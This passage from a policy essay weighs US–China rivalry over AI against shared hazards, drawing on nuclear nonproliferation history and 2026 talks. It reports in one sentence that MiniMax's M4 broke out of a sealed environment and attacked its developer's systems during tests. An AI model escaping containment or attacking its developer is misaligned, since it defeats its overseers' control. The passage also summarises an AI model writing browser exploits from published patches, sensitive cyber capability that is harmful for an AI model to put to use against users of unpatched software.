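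| **Access to dangerous functions**, such as writing attacks on software | Both gain if companies refuse strangers and vet the customers they serve | Each may give its own agencies access that it denies the other | Partly: testers can pose as ordinary customers, but can't see who has special access |
| **Advanced chips** | Both might gain from keeping large numbers of chips from reckless states | The United States gains a lead and China loses computing power | Inspectors can count chips, but buyers can smuggle them or rent them abroad |
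| **Copying through outputs** | Both gain if criminals can't copy a model's skills | Mostly protects American companies from Chinese ones | The copied company sees the questions, but a copier can spread them over many accounts |

Chip limits mostly slow rich and capable states, since a terrorist group is unlikely to train a leading model from scratch. They also make it harder for private attackers to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but criminals may be able to rent the necessary chips. Companies can also use rented chips to avoid export controls. The White House accuses Moonshot of using chips in Thailand, and a US rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access.

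Copying of AI models could become a common concern for the United States and China, but for now each government wants to protect its own country's models. The White House says that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, and Just Security urges Treasury Secretary Bessent to carry out his threat of sanctions against companies that do this. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. A criminal could also use distillation to copy either country's models, perhaps without their safeguards, but neither government has made that its main complaint.

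Limits on dangerous functions and on publishing the most dangerous weights come closest to what both governments need, because they target the harm and don't require either country to give up a model it wants for its own use.

### China's bomb and the treaty of 1968

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials had expected a test, and documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, show that fear of a Chinese bomb had already made them more interested in a worldwide agreement. They had also considered force. President Kennedy used to wonder aloud whether an unmarked aircraft, American or perhaps Soviet, could destroy China's few nuclear plants. An American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about China in July 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action.

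After China's nuclear test, President Johnson asked a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric, what to do. In its January 1965 report, the committee was less concerned about China's one bomb than about the example it set. The test had persuaded other countries that nuclear weapons were "feasible even with modest industrial resources", and it put particular pressure on India and Japan. The apparently low cost of DeepSeek's R1 similarly suggested that advanced AI could be built with modest resources.

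The committee considered letting India or Japan build bombs to balance China's, a response that fits the competitive-defeat framing. It rejected this because Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and eventually Germany might follow. It thought the Soviet Union, with several possible nuclear powers among its neighbours, "probably shares with us a strong interest" in stopping the spread. Soviet leaders had removed Khrushchev two days before the Chinese test, and the committee saw a chance to approach his successors.

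It recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and economic penalties for countries that tried to build them. It also called for restraint by the superpowers, because other countries were unlikely to go without the bomb forever while those two kept racing. Its proposals included cutting long-range nuclear forces by around 30 percent and considering help for the Soviet Union with locks and safety devices for its weapons. Herbert York, who later argued that the United States could have delayed the hydrogen bomb, was among the signatories.

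Johnson kept the report secret and never formally issued the order the committee had drafted to carry it out. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* said the reported reason was a warning that close cooperation with Moscow would seriously weaken the Western alliance. So the committee deserves only part of the credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 1 July 1968. Washington first had to drop its plan for a nuclear force shared with West Germany, which Moscow strongly opposed.

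The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. China could have joined as one of the five but stayed out until 1992. Washington had treated China's nuclear breakthrough as a hazard it shared with Moscow but not with Beijing.

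### India's test and the suppliers' club

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections of exported nuclear equipment but did not cover know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it.

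The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces what followed. Kissinger, then Secretary of State, had been dismissive of the treaty, but he now reasoned that any new nuclear power would threaten dozens of other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries should help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He approached Moscow in October, and by December the Soviet government had agreed to join a meeting of nuclear exporters.

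France took longer to persuade because its diplomats did not want to join what poorer countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear powers. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By November the group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had agreed to supply certain items only under international inspection and to show restraint in selling technology for making bomb fuel.

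The guidelines closed many loopholes, but they were voluntary and could not stop a country from building a bomb with its own technology. They also left out equipment with civilian uses, which Pakistan's buyers soon tried to obtain in Britain. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and started again only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 exposed Iraq's nuclear programme.

Even a weak agreement among suppliers can help, because each supplier loses less by being careful if its competitors are careful too. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition to sell nuclear technology played a key part in India's programme. AI companies have the same problem, since a developer that withholds a useful function may lose customers to one that offers it.

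### When the breakthrough is the main rival's own

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains the 1968 treaty as a deal between the superpowers to control everyone else. France and China had shown Washington and Moscow that allies with their own bombs become harder to lead. The superpowers could force a few countries to comply because most accepted the bargain willingly. Miller (2015) describes another explanation, in which the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India. In a review published by ISSF, a forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti also puts more weight on Soviet worries about West Germany.

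Both explanations depend on the superpowers being far ahead of the countries they wanted to restrain. The treaty let them keep their weapons, so neither had to give up anything it needed against the other. They also needed little trust in each other to see that another nuclear power would make life harder for both.

Kimi K3 came from the main rival, so the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 is a closer parallel than the tests of 1964 and 1974. The United States responded to the 1949 test by developing the hydrogen bomb, and almost 19 years passed before the two countries signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The later tests show that two rivals can cooperate against further spread that threatens them both, but not that a country will cooperate with a rival that has just surprised it.

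The United States and China have a similar interest today, since both are well ahead of any terrorist group in AI and neither wants one to catch up. But unlike the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, China has AI companies that have built much of their business on giving their models away. An agreement to withhold the most dangerous weights would hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly keep theirs private already.

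According to Brown University's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), the superpowers abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and shared nuclear technology with countries on their own side, then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency and place safeguards on this assistance. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme during that period and later regretted it. Beijing might likewise become more cautious about releasing open-weight models if somebody used a Chinese one to attack China.

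Nuclear controls also had a physical basis that AI lacks. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, while anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them. Cooperation against proliferation can fade even when the common danger remains. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China once supported sanctions over the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes but now block them, as their relations with Washington have worsened.

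### How far open models trail

Open weights are the hardest case because a single decision to publish gives the model to honest users, criminals and governments alike. The danger a developer adds by publishing depends on what other models attackers can already get. Researchers often express this as a lag, the number of months since the best closed models reached an open model's current score.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on longer attacks. This is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in UK AISI's earlier tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists estimates of the lag in both hacking and general ability in *Open-weight models*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb reports that the lag on Artificial Analysis's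 index of general ability fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months by June 2026.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The measured lag of open models also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Perhaps some developers train their models to do well on the public questions, in which case the lower figures understate the lag. The figures are also averages over many tasks, so an open model could be nearly level in a dangerous skill even if it is months behind overall.

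An example with invented numbers shows what limiting the publication of model weights might achieve. Suppose the best Chinese open model is three months behind the closed leaders and the best American one is six. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing new weights, the best new open models would be American, and attackers who relied on them would be six months behind instead of three, giving defenders three more months. If only American developers stopped, defenders would gain nothing, because the best open model would still be Chinese. A longer delay requires both countries to act. Even then, the capabilities would still spread eventually, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

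A model several months behind can still do harm. In another Epoch AI study, from late October, GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out the underlying flaws and wrote attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, so access to a better model would not have helped them as much as delivering the repairs faster.

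Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, wrote in June 2026 that Chinese AI systems were powering cyber campaigns against American infrastructure. The Chinese state may be behind some of those campaigns, and it would have the models even if nobody published them. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that only highly capable states could exploit AI fully in advanced cyber operations, but that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It thought the release of capable open models would probably make it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence.

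This evidence only partly supports limits on open weights. Restricting their publication would not stop groups that use commercial models, and faster updates would protect users from attacks like those on Firefox. The argument for limits is stronger for future models and for biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of installing an update.

### The case for open release

Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can. He wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities out of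 open releases. Both can be right, since most hospitals lack the skilled engineers that Hugging Face has.

Price is another advantage. Chatham House cites an estimate from the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and argues that a British ban would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. A16Z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the argument, but lower prices are a real benefit. Researchers anywhere can also study how an open model behaves.

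Researchers' access also matters for joint measures. If Beijing closed its models to keep them from criminals, American testers would lose easy access to them, and Washington would know less about the Chinese government's capabilities.

For China, releasing open-weight models is also an industrial policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how free and cheap models attract users, whose improvements attract more users. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. American chip limits may therefore give China more reason to release open weights, which would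 make misuse by non-state actors harder to control.

### What Americans have proposed

Most proposals in Washington target Chinese developers. Bills such as the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act would tighten chip export controls, and officials have considered a ban on Chinese models. A ban would make American companies less dependent on Chinese technology and less exposed to any backdoors in it, but it would do little about crime because gangs in third countries would not obey it.

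The technology industry has mostly defended open models. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Just Security noted that a 27 July industry letter on open-weight models, dated the day Moonshot published K3's weights, didn't mention China. The letter was therefore an argument about openness in general and didn't address the worry many officials had that week.

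Remler offers a plan between a ban and doing nothing. In his June report, he proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. The assessment of K3's hacking ability took a week. In Just Security in August, he proposed standards for both American and foreign models. They would cover whether attackers can hijack a model or get around its safeguards, whether it contains backdoors, and whether it promotes a foreign adversary's ideology. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the standards first, followed by federal buyers.

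The same results would then justify legal restrictions, for which Remler gives two precedents. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology by limiting internet-connected cars from suppliers subject to Chinese or Russian control. For a similar rule on Chinese AI, Remler prefers to use test results to decide which models, developers and uses to cover.

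A ban like the one on Kaspersky would give Moonshot no reason to improve its safeguards, since no test result could lift it. A rule based on tests might give it one. Remler's standards would treat the danger as shared, but the legal power behind both precedents applies to technology linked to foreign adversaries. An American model that failed the same test would therefore lose customers without facing a similar ban.

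The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed American models for cyber risk but doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. But testing before release matters most for open models.

### Beijing's own limits

In a speech the day after K3's release, Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI as well as human control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggested that limits might now be necessary, although openness had suited both Beijing and its companies until then. Observers had predicted such limits since DeepSeek's R1, but Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, that the releases had continued.

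Chinese officials were already considering restrictions. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* describes a proposal from Chinese legal scholars that would require a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for stronger ones, and would allow the most sensitive to be used only inside China. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was moving towards a system like this for open weights.

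On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's aims of "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control". An American supporter of the shared-hazard framing could state the same aims. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the ministry said the changes weren't directed at any specific country.

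The details fit that description less well. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports how a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster explained the draft rules in late October.

| Part of the draft | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban their export |
| Large models | Apply thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability |
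| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban their export |
| Open-source technology | Grant a licence automatically when the developer reports it |
| Use through websites, apps or a paid connection | Leave it outside the controls |

A model's place in the top ten measures its value to China's competitors, not its danger. K3 is over the size threshold, but a developer that publishes such a model would apparently get a licence automatically. Foreign criminals could still download the weights or pay for access. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already received permission to publish their models and license them abroad. On this account, the draft would do much more to protect Chinese technology from rivals than to protect the world from misuse.

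China's draft export controls contain one rule that both countries might want. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. But a general model that is good at programming can often do both, and GLM-5.3, which wrote the Firefox attacks, became available for download the same month. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the automatic licence would apply to such a model.

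Some Chinese companies have started to limit their own releases. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a December article in the state-run Global Times. In tests, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broken out of a sealed environment and attacked the company's own systems. DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. State media have an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible, but these are the kind of limits Papadatos wants.

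Washington and Beijing could each require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and to withhold it if it exceeded an agreed threshold for helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Neither government would need to inspect the other's laboratories to catch a violation, because each could download the published weights and test them. By then it would be too late to recall the model, but the other government could respond by relaxing its own limits, which gives both sides some reason to comply. Other countries with capable developers would eventually have to join, and some would probably complain of a cartel, as France did in 1975.

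Such a rule would leave the capabilities it withholds with the developer and possibly its government. MiniMax plans to offer M4's withheld capabilities to a small number of approved research institutions in China. That keeps them from criminals, but American officials may suspect that some of those institutions work for the Chinese armed forces. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry when an American company reserves its best hacking model for approved customers. Each government would have to accept that keeping a dangerous capability from criminals can leave it with the rival, where outsiders can't test it.

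## What Washington and Beijing have agreed while competing

The fourth premise of the shared-hazard argument is that the two sides can take joint measures without either exposing itself too much. American and Chinese officials have been testing this since 2024, while their governments compete to win in AI. How far their agreements support the premise depends on what each side had to give up to make them.

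### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that the talks stalled because the delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Neither delegation could give the other what it wanted, since diplomats can say little about testing a model for biological risks and safety experts have no power over chip sales.

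That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter on AI safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement, while Singer says they "failed to deliver meaningful progress". They disagree mostly about how much the agreement was worth. It was the two countries' first agreement on AI and weapons, but it covered only the final decision. AI could still detect an incoming missile, judge whether the warning was real and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation.

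According to the newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and detailed methods for assessing risks, and to bring Britain, France and Russia into the agreement. In the year and a half after Lima, the two governments did neither and held no formal talks on AI risks.

### An American breakthrough seen from Beijing

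In spring 2026 the new model causing alarm was an American one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It was one of several models that had found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Anthropic kept it off general sale and let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. This foreign breakthrough was harder for Beijing to study than R1 or Kimi K3 had been for Washington, because nobody in China could download the weights.

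Chinese experts mostly described Mythos in public as a shared danger. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as evidence that AI was advancing fast and that managing its risks had become a global problem. It warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the means to lead the world towards a working system of rules. The official People's Daily compared AI safety to climate change, as a challenge for both countries.

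These pieces appeared in the days around Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when Chinese writers had good reason to sound cooperative, so they are weak evidence of what officials said in private. A country that is behind also loses little by stressing danger. But these experts weren't asking the United States to stop. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, wanted exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to report incidents, none of which would have held back an American company.

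Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote with more visible resentment at being left out. She said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined, and that AI governance could not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Her complaint was about who makes the rules, not about access to Mythos, though Mythos was a fair example of what worried her, since only partners chosen by an American company could use it.

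China was also catching up. Singer predicted in May that Chinese models would soon be about as capable as Mythos. K3 arrived nine weeks later but was still well behind the best American models at hacking. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agreed that further American restrictions would only push their companies to become more self-sufficient.

#### Whether Mythos brought the two sides together

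Mythos probably did more to bring Washington to the talks than to bring Beijing, since Chinese figures had been asking for them before the model appeared. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume, and in February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

The change on the American side is easier to connect with new models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale and told the banks to prepare. In May he described the planned talks with China as "aimed at halting proliferation" of powerful models to non-state actors. The danger was the same, because if an American company could build such a model, a Chinese company might soon publish one that attackers could use.

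This evidence is circumstantial, since the two presidents also had trade to discuss and would have met anyway. But if this reading is right, an American official responded to an American breakthrough by raising the danger with China. That would mean the country in the lead, which has the most to lose from restraint, treated the breakthrough as a shared hazard.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, as Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) noted. Four days after he left, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the two governments would hold talks on AI. Bessent counted the agreement to hold talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

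Bessent spoke of non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement did not say what the two sides would discuss. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would check the brakes before setting off.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the meantime. On 21 July, five days after the release, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks were planned before K3's release, and they went ahead despite it and despite the American accusation on 8 September that six Chinese companies were copying American models. This is modest evidence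 that a foreign breakthrough need not end cooperation, at least when officials have already arranged it.

The September talks in Manhattan, where Bessent proposed the incident alert system, were part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This added AI to regular meetings that senior officials already attended. The negotiators also avoided the trouble at Geneva by leaving out chip export controls. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

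Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two presidents agreed to the incident channel and a regular dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

#### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the policy in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

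He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, whose interests would not always coincide with theirs. He wanted the two countries to show that they could compete and still act responsibly. In the speech, he rejected the idea that a government must choose one framing, and he supported this with some practical measures. Even with the exchange of testing methods, neither country would see the other's unreleased models.

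#### Shenzhen, 19 November

Presidents Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

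Trump said afterwards that they both thought guardrails, at least at a minimal level, were good. When a reporter asked what a minimal level meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

The next day Bessent announced a firmer commitment on American television, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. Later in the interview, which AsiaOne reported, he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

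A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions is very different from a promise to keep them in control of launching major operations. A system that shoots down missiles within seconds, or a swarm of drones that picks its own targets, makes military decisions without launching a major operation. The first promise would stop both armed forces from using weapons they are developing. The second would hardly affect them, because no government is likely to start a war without a person deciding to.

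Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement. Bessent may have been referring to Xi's remark about human control, in which case he presented a general principle as a rule. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the main evidence for the agreement is one American official's description. The nuclear statement of 2024 was narrower, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

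### The competition in the same months

When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", whereas EconoTimes reports that he opposed global regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still accept strict ones at home or a binding deal with China.

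President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also said that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

#### New limits on chips

On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) said the step limited several countries that had been providing this remote access. The White House had accused Moonshot of using such remote access to train K3.

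Domestic politics partly explained the timing. A growing scandal over advanced American chips reaching China had divided Trump's cabinet, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence. He added that they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips, and guessed that it was many years behind.

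Xi still held the meeting and called for coordination on AI safety. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance is a fragile basis for any arrangement meant to outlast the two leaders.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

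China's main competitive move was to build its own institution, a world organisation for AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published the plan that described AI as a race for global dominance. Xi launched it in Shanghai a year later, the day after K3's release. In his launch speech, according to EconoTimes, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, most of them poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

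The World AI Cooperation Organization could serve either shared safety or national competition. Common safety standards would reduce accidents in countries that have no testing body, many of which already use Chinese models because they are cheap. But writing standards also gives the organisation's founder influence over what other countries buy. Chatham House's view that the organisation was a competitive move is persuasive, although American plans to spread the country's AI and rules abroad are competitive too.

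The two governments also disagree about where countries should discuss AI. In September, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who welcomed the bilateral talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel. Washington rejects global governance and prefers to deal with Beijing directly. Both governments accept only bilateral talks as a setting, which helps explain how they have reached any agreement. Other countries, which would suffer from the same accidents, have no say in these talks.

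### What each side suspects

Many Americans suspect that Chinese officials bring up safety to get something else. The Geneva meeting supports that suspicion, since it was about extreme risks and the Chinese delegation seems to have treated it as a chance to ask for chips. Xi's appeals for cooperation also help him win over governments that resent American power.

The Chinese side has a similar suspicion. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators said the Trump administration called for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks, and it did so with the chip rules of November. Cai warned that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. She would see American proposals to test Chinese models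 and restrict those that fail as an example of this.

Neither theory fits the dates well. The Chinese commentators explained Washington's interest partly by the partnerships China announced in July, but Washington had agreed in May to hold talks, before both the partnerships and K3. If Beijing wanted talks only to win relief from chip controls, it had little reason to accept the incident channel in September, when the negotiators had left those controls out, or to keep asking for coordination after Washington tightened them.

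The record of 2026 is easier to explain if both governments are somewhat afraid of AI and very suspicious of each other than if they are only pretending to be afraid. It doesn't prove that either is sincere. Beijing may simply be patient, Washington had worried about Chinese models since R1, and a government can want both safety and an advantage from the same meeting.

Cai describes the security dilemma in almost the same terms as Jervis, and sees common guardrails as the way out of it.

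### Advice from Washington, Beijing and Shanghai

Outside experts in the two countries disagree less than their governments do. Singer wants narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now invests more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the tests' results were similar to his company's. The two countries could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem.

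Singer thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge of subjects such as biology that would make a model more dangerous. He also wants American officials to consult the leading AI companies, which know best what a conversation might give away. He acknowledges that these companies have a stake in what stays secret, and they might call almost anything a trade secret.

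Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a similarly modest technical exchange. Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and would start with narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk. An American official could accept nearly all of her proposals without changing Bessent's policy.

Cai and Singer differ more over the terms of cooperation. Cai insists on reciprocity, so a programme in which American testers examined Chinese models and shared nothing about their own would fail at once. She also wants poorer countries to take part, while Singer wants the two leading powers to lay the foundation first. His approach is faster but could produce the closed club that Cai objects to.

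Singer says Washington should refuse any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would loosen export controls in return for Chinese promises to make AI safer. One good reason to refuse is that China could count the chips on the day they arrived, but the United States might wait years to learn whether Chinese companies had kept their promises. It also could not take back any models those companies had trained in the meantime.

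But if the United States refuses to negotiate over chips, which are what Beijing most wants from it, it has little to offer in return for a commitment that would hurt China, such as a Chinese promise to withhold the country's most capable open-weight models. The talks will then probably produce only measures that each side would accept without getting anything in return. The two countries might still reach a bargain if each accepted the same kind of limit, on something the other could check.

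### What the promises cost

Measured this way, the agreements so far have been cheap.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Whether the other side could tell if it was broken |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Almost none, since neither government was known to want AI to decide | No, because command systems are secret |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Some embarrassment, and a few details of what went wrong | Sometimes, if the victim traces the incident itself |
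| Exchange of testing methods (expected, November 2026) | Some knowledge that could also help a developer improve a model | Partly: each sees what it receives, but not what the other holds back |
| Humans take part in military decisions (November 2026, as Bessent describes it) | Very little for major operations, a great deal if it covered drones and missile defence | Hardly, because a weapon can look the same with or without a person in control |

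A promise that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of what a government wants. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to seek dominance or only security. If a government seeking dominance would make a certain promise 95 percent of the time, and one seeking only security would make it 99 percent of the time, hearing the promise raises the chance that Beijing wants only security from 50 to 51 percent. If the promise required more sacrifice, and a government seeking dominance would make it 20 percent of the time and one seeking only security 70 percent, the chance would rise to 78 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington.

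The promises may still be useful. An incident channel can prevent a mistaken retaliation even if neither side trusts the other's long-term aims, and exchanging testing methods might make both countries' models a little safer. The negotiations have also given officials some practice in discussing AI with each other, which they had barely done for two years. The dialogue continued after a Chinese breakthrough, an accusation of theft and a new round of chip limits, whereas China broke off its maritime talks with the United States over a single visit to Taiwan. But the dialogue has lasted only six months, and both presidents had other reasons to want good relations.

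Premise 4 therefore holds for everything the two governments have agreed to, but partly because they have agreed to so little. None of it requires either country to slow a training run, delay a release, admit an inspector or show the other an unreleased model. Those measures could reduce the danger much more, but unlike the existing agreements, they could leave a country exposed if its rival cheated. The record from 2024 to 2026 doesn't show whether Washington and Beijing would accept them, because neither has publicly offered the other such a limit.

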